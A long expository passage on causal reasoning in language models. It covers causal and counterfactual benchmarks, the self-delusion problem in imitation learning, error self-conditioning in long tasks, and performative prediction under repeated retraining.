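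*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fairly small, open models can undo a change as well as make one. Each model answered a question, answered it again with one assumption changed, then restored the assumption and answered a third time. A consistent model's third answer should match its first. On school mathematics problems, most models were accurate more often than they were consistent, while on short computer programs the reverse was usually true. Accuracy on ordinary questions is therefore a poor guide to how well a model handles changes. However, a model that ignored both changes would also pass the consistency test.

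### Recognising when the data can't answer

In CLadder and CauSim, the question supplies what the model needs. CausalDS, Leban and colleagues' benchmark from October 2026, also includes questions whose answers the data can't determine. It generates each test case, which they call a scene, in several steps:

1. A program draws a causal diagram, sometimes with hidden variables.
2. A language model turns the diagram into a story about a realistic subject, and a second check confirms that the story matches the diagram.
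3. The program simulates a table of data from the diagram. In harder scenes, it replaces some variables with several noisy measurements and gives their true values for only a few rows.
4. The agent being tested reads the story, analyses the data by writing code without internet access, and answers a question.

For example, in the story about subsidised irrigation, the subsidy is an instrument, but an instrument alone isn't enough to identify irrigation's average effect on erosion. An agent that gives a number for this effect fails the task. An agent also fails if it abstains when the effect is identifiable, so it can't score well by always abstaining.

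Leban and colleagues tested 12 models three times on an exam of 100 tasks modelled on real datasets, and on a harder one of 200 tasks. About a third of the first exam and half of the second consisted of binary tasks, which an agent either passes or fails. These include the decisions about whether to abstain. The table gives the average share of binary tasks that seven of the models passed, and the share that they passed in all three runs:

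| Model | Realistic exam | All three runs | Hard exam | All three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 94.1% | 90.4% | 86.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 76.5% | 65.2% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 70.6% | 69.0% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.7% | 67.6% | 64.5% | 57.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.5% | 64.7% | 83.9% | 81.4% |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8% | 64.7% | 73.0% | 68.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 61.8% | 85.4% | 81.4% |

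GPT-6 Astra clearly leads on both exams. On the realistic exam, differences of a few points between the other models mean little, because the exam has only about 34 binary tasks, each worth about three points.

Claude Fable 5.1's score on the realistic exam is misleadingly low because its provider's safety filters blocked some answers, and a missing answer to a binary task counts as a failure. Leban and colleagues removed scenes that had triggered a refusal in a trial run before drawing the hard exam, and Fable came second on that exam's binary tasks. Its rise from 68.6% to 85.4% between the two exams is therefore not evidence that it handles harder problems better.

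All the models inferred the causal diagram from the story almost perfectly, but they differed in how well they reasoned from it. The most common reasoning error was treating an effect as identifiable when it wasn't, usually because the story contained an instrument. Some models that answered nearly every identifiable question correctly abstained on only about half of the unidentifiable ones. This error is particularly dangerous for an agent because it produces a precise but unsupported figure.

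The models were also too confident in their numerical estimates. Their 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. In three-quarters of the misses, the interval was centred on the right value but too narrow. On the hard exam, GPT-6 Astra ranked only fourth overall, behind GLM 5.3, Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, because its intervals were weak.

Since CausalDS creates new scenes, models can't have memorised the answers. But its generator, like CLadder's, is public, so future models could learn its patterns. Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping such generators private or comparing every model with a simple one trained on the public examples.

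### Explaining what might have been

Outside textbooks, people often ask what-if questions with no single right answer. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, August 2026) presents WhatIfBench, a benchmark of 220 such questions, including what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. GPT-5.5 scored highest of six models with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1.

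Half of the score measures whether the answer spells out each causal link it relies on, and the other half measures whether it covers points on a checklist written for that question. The most common fault in the weaker answers was a missing step between a cause and its supposed effect. All six models did better on science and technology than on history and society.

These scores measure how well a model explains its answers, not whether the answers are right, so a detailed and coherent but false account of a world without smartphones could score highly. GPT-5.4 graded the answers, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of human judges (a correlation of 0.83). But no people answered the questions, so we can't tell whether 64.6 is above or below what an expert would get.

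### Predicting real experiments

Randomised experiments provide a better check, because they show what an intervention did. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans, covering 476 measured effects. The researchers asked GPT-4 to answer as a variety of Americans would, with and without the treatment, and took the difference between the two sets of answers as its forecast. The forecasts correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

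GPT-4 might have read about some of the results in training, but its accuracy remained high for studies not yet published, which it could not have seen. *Nature* later published a version of the study, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The study's findings are good evidence that passive training can teach a model something about the effects of new interventions, at least when the intervention is something people read or see in a survey.

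A high correlation doesn't guarantee accurate effect sizes, though. A forecaster who always predicted twice the true effect would have a correlation of 1. Someone choosing between two messages could still use these forecasts, but someone deciding whether a message is worth its cost could wrongly conclude that it is.

Simulated people can also seem realistic but respond wrongly to a treatment. Suppose 60% of people donate to a charity without a message and 70% donate after reading one. One model predicts 55% and 65%, and another predicts 60% in both cases. Both are off by five points on average, but only the first correctly predicts that the message raises the donation rate by ten points.

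*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) found in real experiments that, as in the invented hospital, a better fit to existing behaviour didn't mean a better forecast of what an intervention would do. Models that imitated individual answers about equally well differed widely in how accurately they estimated effects. The researchers also selected prompts by how well they reproduced the answers of untreated people, the only answers available before an experiment. Adding example answers to the prompt then made the estimated effect less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. In the worst cases, the error rose from 16.4 to 36.7 percentage points.

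Training on more records of existing behaviour may not solve this. According to *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), training a model on a company's user data should make the simulated users more realistic, but it doesn't push the model to learn a treatment's effect if the treatment doesn't vary in the data. The paper suggests also training on data from past experiments, with the treated and untreated groups kept separate.

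The most recent evidence is *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (October 2026), which tested how well language models could forecast the effects of economists' experiments from their registered plans. The models had no internet access, and the researchers used the models' training cutoff dates to guard against memorised results. The researchers describe the forecasts as generally very accurate, and the models gave wider ranges for effects that were harder to predict. Some economists may have revised their plans after seeing early results, which could have given the models information about the outcomes.

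### Answering a causal question and noticing one

All of these tests use questions that someone has already identified as causal. CLadder states the intervention, METER describes a hypothetical change, and the survey experiments include a treatment and a comparison group. CausalDS leaves more to the agent, but including abstention in its answer format gives the agent a hint.

A hospital manager would probably phrase the question without mentioning an intervention. She might ask a model for the death rate of untreated patients, get the correct figure of 24%, and stop the treatment. Or she might ask for a list of patients who can safely go without it, although using that list would be an intervention. To answer well, the model has to account for how its answer will change who goes untreated. A model could pass every task in CausalDS and still fail to do this. Xun's small models, for instance,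 often relied on misleading correlations even when given experimental results.

Researchers could measure the difference with existing material by giving an agent the irrigation story and its data, then asking which farms should irrigate instead of asking for the average effect. They could compare how often it points out the problem with how often it abstains when asked for the effect directly. An agent that notices the problem might still act against its own judgement, so the test should record what it does as well as what it writes.

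An agent also has to be right consistently. A person who asks for a single analysis can check it, but an agent that makes the same kind of judgement every day will eventually act on a wrong one. On the realistic exam, GPT-5.5 passed 94% of the binary tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 71% all three times. GPT-6 Astra was much more consistent, passing 100% at least once and 94% all three times.

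With scores this high, it makes sense to have a separate program ask the model, before each important action, which effect the action relies on and whether the available data identify it. However, the stories in CausalDS describe all the relevant causes, including the hidden ones. Real hospital records have no such story, so the model would first have to recognize that doctors might have been responding to something nobody wrote down.

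## What goes wrong when a model treats its own actions as evidence?

The doctors in the invented hospital know how ill each patient is, so their choices are evidence of the patient's condition. Similarly, if a mechanic replaces a pump, the old one was probably faulty. A model trained on records of experts learns to draw such conclusions. When the model takes over the work, its own choices replace the expert's in the record. It then draws the same conclusions from them, even though it chose without knowing what the expert knew. This error, in which a model treats an action it generated as evidence about hidden facts, is called self-delusion.

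*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this problem with an imagined fast-food assistant. The assistant tells a customer that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer replies that the menu has tacos instead, and the assistant agrees. When the customer asks again, the assistant says that it has cheeseburgers.

### The prize-or-frog problem

Ortega and colleagues' simplest example has two closed boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records that list only which box she opened and what she found.

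The model forecasts the expert perfectly. Before she chooses, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once she opens box 1, Bayes' rule reveals where the prize must be:

P(prize in 1 | opens 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

The model then predicts with certainty that she will find the prize, and she does.

Now the model plays, imitating the expert by drawing a box at random from its own forecast. Suppose it draws box 1. If it treats this choice as it treated the expert's, the same calculation makes it certain that box 1 holds the prize. It would have been equally certain about box 2 if it had drawn that instead, but it will find a frog half the time.

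The right calculation treats the choice as an intervention. A random draw can't depend on where the prize is, so the probability that the prize is in box 1 stays at 1/2:

P(finds prize | do(opens 1)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

This is the adjustment formula from the hospital example, with the prize's location in place of severity. As in that example, the model can't determine from the records alone which calculation to use. If opening a box made the prize appear in it, the records would look the same, and the model would be right to be certain of finding it.

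### Learning the wrong lesson from failure

In the box game, a single look inside ends the delusion. In longer tasks it can persist, because the model weighs the false evidence from its choices against the real evidence from their results.

Ortega and colleagues show this with a five-armed slot machine. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each other arm 10% of the time. A model is given all these figures, but not which arm is best, and imitates the expert for 20 rounds.

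Suppose it starts with arm 3, which has a 20% chance of being the best. The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one, so a model that counts its own pull as evidence multiplies the odds by 6. A failure to pay out should divide the odds by 3. Together, the two steps double them:

| Result of the first pull | Chance that arm 3 is best, counting the pull as evidence | Chance that arm 3 is best, using only the result |
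|---|---|---|
| No payout | 33% | 8% |
| Payout | 82% | 43% |

Each pull of arm 3 at least doubles the odds again, even if the arm never pays. In one of Ortega and colleagues' three runs with this error, the model pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although the arm paid out only five times. In another run the model settled mostly on arm 2, and in the third it happened to find the best arm. When the model treated its pulls as interventions, it tried more arms at first, and by the end of all three runs it was mostly pulling the best one.

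### When the problem disappears

Self-delusion can occur only when the expert's choices depend on information missing from the model's observations. If those observations include the prize's location, the expert's choice adds no information about it, and both calculations give the same answer. The problem is also small when the observations include nearly everything the expert reacted to, as when a driver brakes for a pedestrian who is clearly visible on the car's camera. The agents that learned to experiment by imitating an expert program avoided the problem for the same reason.

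A larger model or more records of the same kind would not help with self-delusion. Small imitation mistakes that compound are a different problem, because they would stop if the model predicted the expert perfectly. In the box game, the model predicts the expert perfectly but is still wrong about the results of its own actions.

### Training with an expert's corrections

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called counterfactual teaching. Each step of training goes as follows:

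1. The model gives a probability for each action the expert might take.
2. It draws its own action from these probabilities, and that action takes effect.
3. The expert, who knows the hidden facts, names the action she would have taken.
4. The model gets a penalty of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to her action. Her answer then disappears from the record.

The model also learns to predict what happens after its own actions, using the ordinary penalty for wrong forecasts. In the box game, it would find a frog about half the time and learn to forecast a probability of 1/2.

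The method works because the history now contains the model's own actions, which it chose without access to the hidden facts. To predict the expert's next answer, the model has to infer those facts from the results of its actions. Ortega and colleagues show that a sufficiently flexible model trained this way learns to treat past actions as interventions when it makes forecasts.

But the expert has to know the hidden facts and be available during training, because recordings can't replace her. If a recorded expert opened box 1 and the model opens box 2, the recording doesn't show what happens next. Switching to a recording that starts with box 2 doesn't help either, because in that recording the prize was in box 2.

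Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, show that recordings can be used to correct for some hidden influences on actions under stronger assumptions. In their example, airline staff set ticket prices using seasonal knowledge that is missing from the data, while operating costs that the staff don't know also shift the prices. If these shifts simply add to the intended price, and shifts separated by more than a known delay are independent of each other, older history can serve as an instrumental variable to remove their influence.

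This fixes the part of the problem caused by the noise. The staff's seasonal knowledge is still hidden, and the learned policy infers what it can of that knowledge from past states and actions. Once those actions are the model's own, that inference could bring back the error in the box game.

### Expecting to play badly later

An action is also evidence about who is acting, and so about how well that player will do later. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a second error that follows from this, called predictor-policy incoherence. In this error, a model chooses its first move as if a typical player from the training data would make the later ones.

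In a three-card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, so playing them is the best plan. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses.

Suppose a model learns from players who choose every card at random. To get good play out of it, we ask what players do in games that they go on to win. Among all games, 1/8 have three diamonds and win. Another 1/2 start with a heart, and half of those win, which makes 1/4. So among winning games, the share that start with a diamond is

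(1/8) / (1/8 + 1/4) = 1/3

The model opens with a diamond, the best card, only one time in three, less often than the random players did. A diamond was a poor start for those players because three times out of four they later spoiled it with a heart. The model wouldn't do that, because every winning game that starts with a diamond continues with two more. After a first diamond, it would play two more and be certain to win. Its forecast is correct for random players, but it is the wrong one for choosing the model's own first card, because the model would play the later cards differently.

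Self-delusion makes a model too confident in its choices, while incoherence makes it avoid plans that need several good moves in a row.

Retraining on the model's own games fixes the error in this example. After the first round of training, the model wins every game it opens with a diamond and half of those it opens with a heart. If we keep only the winning games and train on them, the odds of opening with a diamond double, and they double again each time we repeat this:

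| Round of training | Odds of diamond to heart | Share of games opened with a diamond | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (random players' games) | 1 : 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 (own games) | 1 : 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 2 : 1 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 4 | 4 : 1 | 4/5 | 9/10 |
| 5 | 8 : 1 | 8/9 | 17/18 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that this process leads to the best possible play in any game with finitely many states, actions and rounds, as long as the original players sometimes tried every action. Self-delusion disappears even sooner in their simplest setting, which has one hidden fact and one action. A model of a stock trader with inside information predicts a profit on every trade. If it trades at random and trains on the results, it learns that half of its trades lose money. In both cases, the new information comes from how the model's own actions turn out in the real game or market.

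### Tests in simple games

Douglas and colleagues tested both errors with small Decision Transformers. These networks learn to continue game records that include the result, so a user can ask for a win by putting a winning result at the start of the record.

In the first test, the model opens a padlock by flipping 15 switches one at a time. Ten of the switches have the same correct setting in every game, and the other five change at random. The experts in the training data know the whole code, so the model learns that the lock opens once an expert has flipped the last switches. When it flips them itself, it is far too confident that the lock will open. Douglas and colleagues measured the gap between its forecast and the true probability on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. Training the model on its own attempts, with the failures labelled, reduced the gap from 1.39 to 0.18, but its success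 rate barely rose, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

For the second test, a model learned from all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe and then played to win against a random opponent. A win scored 1 and a draw 0.5. Douglas and colleagues retrained it twice on its own games:

| | Average score when playing first | Incoherence when playing first | Average score when playing second | Incoherence when playing second |
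|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.71 | 4.5 | 0.62 | 6.1 |
| After one round | 0.82 | 4.0 | 0.68 | 5.2 |
| After two rounds | 0.83 | 4.6 | 0.68 | 5.7 |

The model played better, but its incoherence fell after the first round and rose again after the second. This doesn't refute the theory, under which a fall is guaranteed only in the long run, but it does mean that something else about the extra training may explain the better scores. The padlock test is better evidence for the theory's mechanism, because the quantity that should fall under the theory did fall.

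### Building on an invented fact

For a language model, the user's words are observations and its own words are actions, but both end up in the same text. Douglas and colleagues describe a model that names "Maxwell" as the author of a research paper without enough information to tell who wrote it. People who name an author in writing usually know who it is. If the model treats its own guess as equally good evidence, it will continue as if Maxwell were the real author.

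Self-delusion could explain what a model does after it makes a wrong guess, but not why it guessed in the first place. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that ordinary training would produce such guesses even from text without any mistakes. In its example, a leading open model was asked three times for a person's birthday and gave three different wrong dates, although it was told to answer only if it knew.

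Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether a number is prime. The models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No". That first answer was often wrong, and the models then made false claims to justify it. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9677 isn't prime because it equals 13 × 745, but when asked separately it recognised that 13 isn't a factor. In new conversations, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

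So the models knew enough to reject most of these claims, and failed to because they had already answered. Self-delusion would look like this, since people who write that a number isn't prime usually know a factor. But people also defend wrong answers with bad arguments, and the experiment can't distinguish self-delusion from learned imitation of that behavior.

Asking the models to think step by step before answering eliminated errors on one set of questions and reduced the error rates on the other two to at most 10% and 30%. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a false claim that it could reject when asked about it separately. Reasoning first left GPT-4 with fewer wrong answers to justify, but it still built on mistakes in its reasoning.

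Similar snowballing occurs when several models work in sequence. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) found that GPT-4o's ability to detect invented facts fell by 21 percentage points as the facts passed through four stages of a pipeline. But each later model receives the false claim from outside, so the problem is misplaced trust in a source, which only resembles self-delusion.

### Errors that lead to more errors

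In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a task that needs no hidden information. The prompt lists words with a number for each. On each turn, the user names a word and the model adds its number to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. If a model kept up 99% accuracy on each turn, half of its runs would still be flawless after 68 turns. But even for Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main comparison, the share of flawless runs fell below half within 15 turns.

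Accuracy on single turns also fell as the task went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had given before, so wrong totals carried over from earlier turns alone don't explain the drop. To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the lower the accuracy, an effect they call self-conditioning.

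Bigger models performed better with long histories. Those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 if all the earlier answers were correct, but errors in the history still reduced their accuracy.

A perfect predictor of human records would also treat its own errors as evidence about the writer. Suppose 90% of the clerks who keep ledgers make errors in 1% of entries and the other 10% make errors in 20%. A model of these clerks predicts a 2.9% chance of an error in the first entry. After one error, the chance that the clerk is careless rises from 10% to 69%, so the model predicts a 14% chance of an error in the next entry. If the model is writing the ledger itself, it now has a 14% chance of making that error. Its first error came from a random draw and wasn't evidence that the writer was careless, but the model continues as if it were.

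On this account, self-conditioning is close to Douglas and colleagues' second error, because the hidden fact is what kind of writer produced the text. Sinha and colleagues explain it similarly, as a drift towards a personality that makes errors. Their experiment shows that errors in the history cause more errors, but not what the models infer about the writer, if anything.

Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because the training rewards success rather than a likely continuation, and because the models worked out each turn without referring back to their earlier answers. Asking other models to reason step by step was not enough to prevent self-conditioning, and asking models to check their previous totals had mixed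 results. Removing older turns from the context helped, but that works only when a task doesn't depend on them.

The evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed agent runs and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. But they counted cases such as an agent repeating the same mistake, which can happen for many reasons.

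### Copying and other explanations

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) ran the bandit experiments that come closest to Ortega and colleagues' slot machine. They showed Google's Gemma 2 models a history of pulls on ten arms, with the payouts, in which one arm appeared many times. The model with 2 billion parameters chose the most frequent arm 96% of the time, even if it paid badly. The model with 27 billion did so only 14% of the time and usually chose the arm that had paid best. Self-delusion would produce the small model's behaviour, but so would a tendency to repeat whatever is common in the prompt.

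*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) separated these explanations for six small models that use software tools. When the transcript contained a failed tool call and its error message, the probability of making the same call again rose from 0.06 to 0.54 among four options. Most of the effect remained when Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, and 83% of the effect came from having the text of the call in view. Describing the failure without repeating the call removed 76% of the effect. Deleting the attempt made exact repeats more common, because it returned the model to the situation that had led to the mistake.

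A wrong number can also persist because the obvious next step is to continue from it. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B number the records in a long ledger, and it made no errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval added 10 to one number in the model's history, the model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. In 20 further runs with a reminder of the true count before every message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps. The task required only adding one to the last number, and Serval accepts that several mechanisms fit the result.

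Some of the harm attributed to earlier failures may instead come from tasks the agent can't solve. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) fits a model to results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and estimates that a failed attempt that the agent can still see makes later steps 7.1 times as likely to go wrong. The estimate rests on agents solving 81.2% of problems within three attempts, when independent attempts should have solved 98.6%, which implies a success rate of about 76% per attempt. But suppose an agent can never solve 18.8% of the problems and solves the others 93.5% of the time. It would also succeed in about 76% of first attempts and solve 81.2% of problems within three, even if its earlier failures did no harm.

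*FC-SWE* (2026) avoids this difficulty by comparing retries with and without feedback on the failed attempt. These are the shares of failed software tasks that each model solved on its second attempt:

| Model | With feedback on the failure | Fresh attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.6% | 13.7% |
| After standard reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 18.6% |
| After training to recover from failures | 19.0% | 17.0% |

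Feedback made the first two models slightly worse and the third slightly better. When the third model saw only its failed code, without the test results, its success rate dropped to 15.7%, below that of a fresh attempt. This fits Ortega and colleagues' principle that an agent can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves.

Agents also recover from many of their mistakes. In the sample of error pairs in *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents recovered on their own from 56.8% of later errors, and from 76.0% when the later error was of the same type as the earlier one. The paper interprets this as recovering once helping an agent recover again, although some types of error may just be easier to recover from.

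### Whose mistake is it?

Testing for self-delusion requires comparing how a model treats its own statements with how it treats identical statements from someone else. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer. Fourteen open models without special training in reasoning reached the right answer 64.5% less often, on average, when the error was in their own text. For example, a model that succeeded 80% of the time with the user's error would succeed about 28% of the time with its own.

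These models appear to trust a claim merely because they wrote it, which a model without self-delusion would not do. But Tsui's other results suggest a simpler cause, that the models rarely saw anyone correct their own mistakes during the later stages of training. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89% of the gap, and further training on 5,306 examples of correction removed 76%. The planted errors also exaggerate the practical problem. When Tsui showed models mistakes they had actually made, presented as if they came from a user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

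A version of the box game would be a more direct test. Researchers could show a language model 20 records of an expert who always finds the prize, tell the model that it must now choose without knowing where the prize is, and ask afterwards how likely its box is to contain the prize. The right answer is 50%. It would be 100% in a second version where the expert chooses the box, and 50% in a third where a coin toss decides. If the model answered 100% about its own choice, copying the expert couldn't explain the answer, because the model was asked what is in the box, not which box to open next.

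Passing this test would not show how the model behaves in ordinary use, because the instructions state which information the expert had and the model lacked. In a harder version, researchers could ask the model who wrote an obscure paper, then ask how likely its guess is to be right. They would compare this figure with the probability the model assigns to the same name in a new conversation, where it hasn't already written that name.

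## What happens when a model is retrained on data it has influenced?

Retraining let the model in the three-card game win nearly every time. At the invented hospital, a model that retrained on all its records would have kept withholding treatment for three years. Both models learned from data they had helped produce, so the effect of retraining must depend on how the model changes the data.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, set out the standard framework for studying this. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that forecasts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The framework describes such responses with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data that appear once a model with parameters θ is in use. In causal terms, this is the interventional distribution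 under do(model = θ). A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it induces itself:

PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data its deployment produces, so retraining on those data would return the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data its own deployment produces. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that stability is much easier to check, because it requires only the data from one deployment, while checking optimality requires knowing how every other model would change the data.

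### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with coins whose bias depends on the forecast. Each coin has a mark x, which is +1 or −1. The model forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θx, and the coin then lands heads with probability

1/2 + (μ + b × θ)x

Here μ is the base effect of the mark and b is the strength of the feedback from the forecast. Let both be 0.2. If the model forecasts 50% for every coin, θ is 0 and coins marked +1 land heads 70% of the time. Training on these records gives θ = 0.2, a forecast of 70% for these coins. But when that model is used, they land heads 74% of the time. With repeated retraining, θ rises to 0.24, then 0.248, then 0.2496, and settles at μ/(1 − b) = 0.25, the stable model.

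The optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2b), or about 0.333. The table compares the three models on coins marked +1, with squared error as the loss:

| Model | θ | Forecast of heads | Actual share of heads | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The optimal model has the lowest loss even though its forecast is too high. If a coin lands heads with probability p, even a perfect forecast has an average loss of p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2. By forecasting 83.3%, the optimal model pushes the coins further from 50% and makes them easier to predict. This unavoidable loss falls from 0.188 to 0.179, and the error in the forecast adds back only 0.004. In this example, only the stable model's forecasts match the outcomes they help produce. A system that minimised performative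 risk directly would lower its loss by steering the outcome.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The strong convexity γ is the minimum upward curvature of the loss, and the smoothness constant β is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change by one unit. For the simplest squared loss, (θ − y)²/2, both γ and β are 1, so the condition is that the data shift less than the parameters do. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold.

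If the condition fails, retraining may never settle on one model. When the loss is linear, retraining can alternate between the two most extreme models, no matter how weak the feedback is.

Decisions based on a threshold also break the condition, because a tiny change in the forecast can change the outcome completely. Suppose a school tutors all its students whenever the forecast dropout rate is 50% or more. With tutoring nobody drops out, and without it everybody does. If the school retrains on the latest year's records, its forecasts alternate between 0% and 100% and are wrong every year. No stable model exists. Perdomo and colleagues give the same example in abstract form and show that the optimal forecast is exactly 50%. The school would then tutor everyone every year and nobody would drop out, so the forecast would still be wrong.

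If the school instead retrained on all past records, starting from a forecast of 0%, its next forecasts would be 100%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50%, 43%, and so on towards 50%. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a random mixture of the successive models from common training methods, including this one, is stable under much weaker assumptions. A mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower loss on the pooled data. The school's mixture is nearly stable, since its forecasts are near 50% and about half of the students drop out. But the school tutors in only about half of the years, and tutoring every year would have kept everyone in school.

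Finding such a mixture used to require many deployments, which is a problem for a company that can replace its model only a few dozen times a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduced the number to roughly d × log(1/e) for a model with d parameters and a permitted error of e. Cutting the permitted error from 1/100 to 1/10,000 therefore only about doubles the number of deployments. The method works no matter how the data change in response to the model, as long as the loss is convex.

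A single stable model can be much harder to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proved that just beyond the limit on feedback, finding one is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient method. In the worst case, any procedure based on retraining needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

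### Settling on the worst model

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proved that the only stable model can have the highest performative risk of any model, even when retraining reliably converges to it.

In a bus-company version of their example, the company chooses a level of service θ, and demand for buses, z, is 0.75θ. The net benefit is θz − θ²/2. With service at 8, demand is 6 and the benefit is 8 × 6 − 32 = 16. An analyst who treats demand as fixed at 6 will recommend cutting service to 6, expecting the benefit to rise to 18. But demand then falls to 4.5, and the benefit is only 9. The next analysis recommends cutting service to 4.5, and repeating the process drives both service and demand toward zero.

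At that point nobody wants to ride, so the data fully support the decision to run no buses. Yet any other level of service would do better, and the more service, the greater the benefit. Each analysis was accurate about demand at the time but left out the effect of service on demand.

In Miller and colleagues' example, this happens when the sensitivity is between half the convergence limit and the full limit. Perdomo and colleagues had proved that stable and optimal models are close together when feedback is weak, but here their bound is too loose to rule anything out. Miller and colleagues recommend estimating how the data respond to different models, then using that estimate to choose a model. The bus company could learn the figure of 0.75 by comparing demand at two levels of service.

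### Signals that the model does not influence

Many real systems have strong feedback. On a video platform, what people watch may depend more on what the platform shows them than on how good the videos are. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what retraining does in such cases. Each round has three steps:

1. The platform predicts how long people will watch each video, and gives videos with high predictions a better position.
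2. The average watch time is then a × quality + b × prediction. Quality is the stable signal, which the model doesn't influence, a is its strength, and b is the strength of the feedback.
3. The platform fits a new model to these watch times, with a penalty δ on large predictions.

The penalty is a form of regularisation, which usually serves to stop a model from fitting noise. Here it limits the feedback. The new prediction is

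(a × quality + b × old prediction) / (1 + δ)

If this process settles, it settles at a/(1 + δ − b) times the quality. The table shows the process for a video of quality 1, with an initial prediction of 0 and a = 1. We can treat quality and watch time as differences from the average video, so both can be negative.

| Feedback b | Penalty δ | First four predictions | Eventual prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
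| 0.5 | 0 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.88 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.13 | Grows without limit |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0.88, 1.16, 1.37 | 2 |

In the first and last rows, the influence of the initial prediction shrinks every round, while quality contributes again each time. The eventual predictions therefore rank videos by quality, even in the last row, where the feedback is stronger than the signal.

But the prediction in the last row is too low. When the platform predicts 2, people watch for 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4. With a penalty of 1, the prediction is always half the watch time it is fitted to. Hardt accepts that retraining recovers the ranking but not the absolute numbers. That may be enough for ordering videos, but it would mislead a doctor who needs to know whether a patient's risk is 10% or 20%.

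An accurate model exists when b is 1.5, but it predicts −2 for the same video. The platform would hide the video, and people would watch it for 1 + 1.5 × (−2) = −2, matching the prediction. Hardt shows how to calculate the unpenalised stable model after two rounds of retraining and suggests jumping straight to it. When b is above 1, that would reverse the ranking, putting the best videos last.

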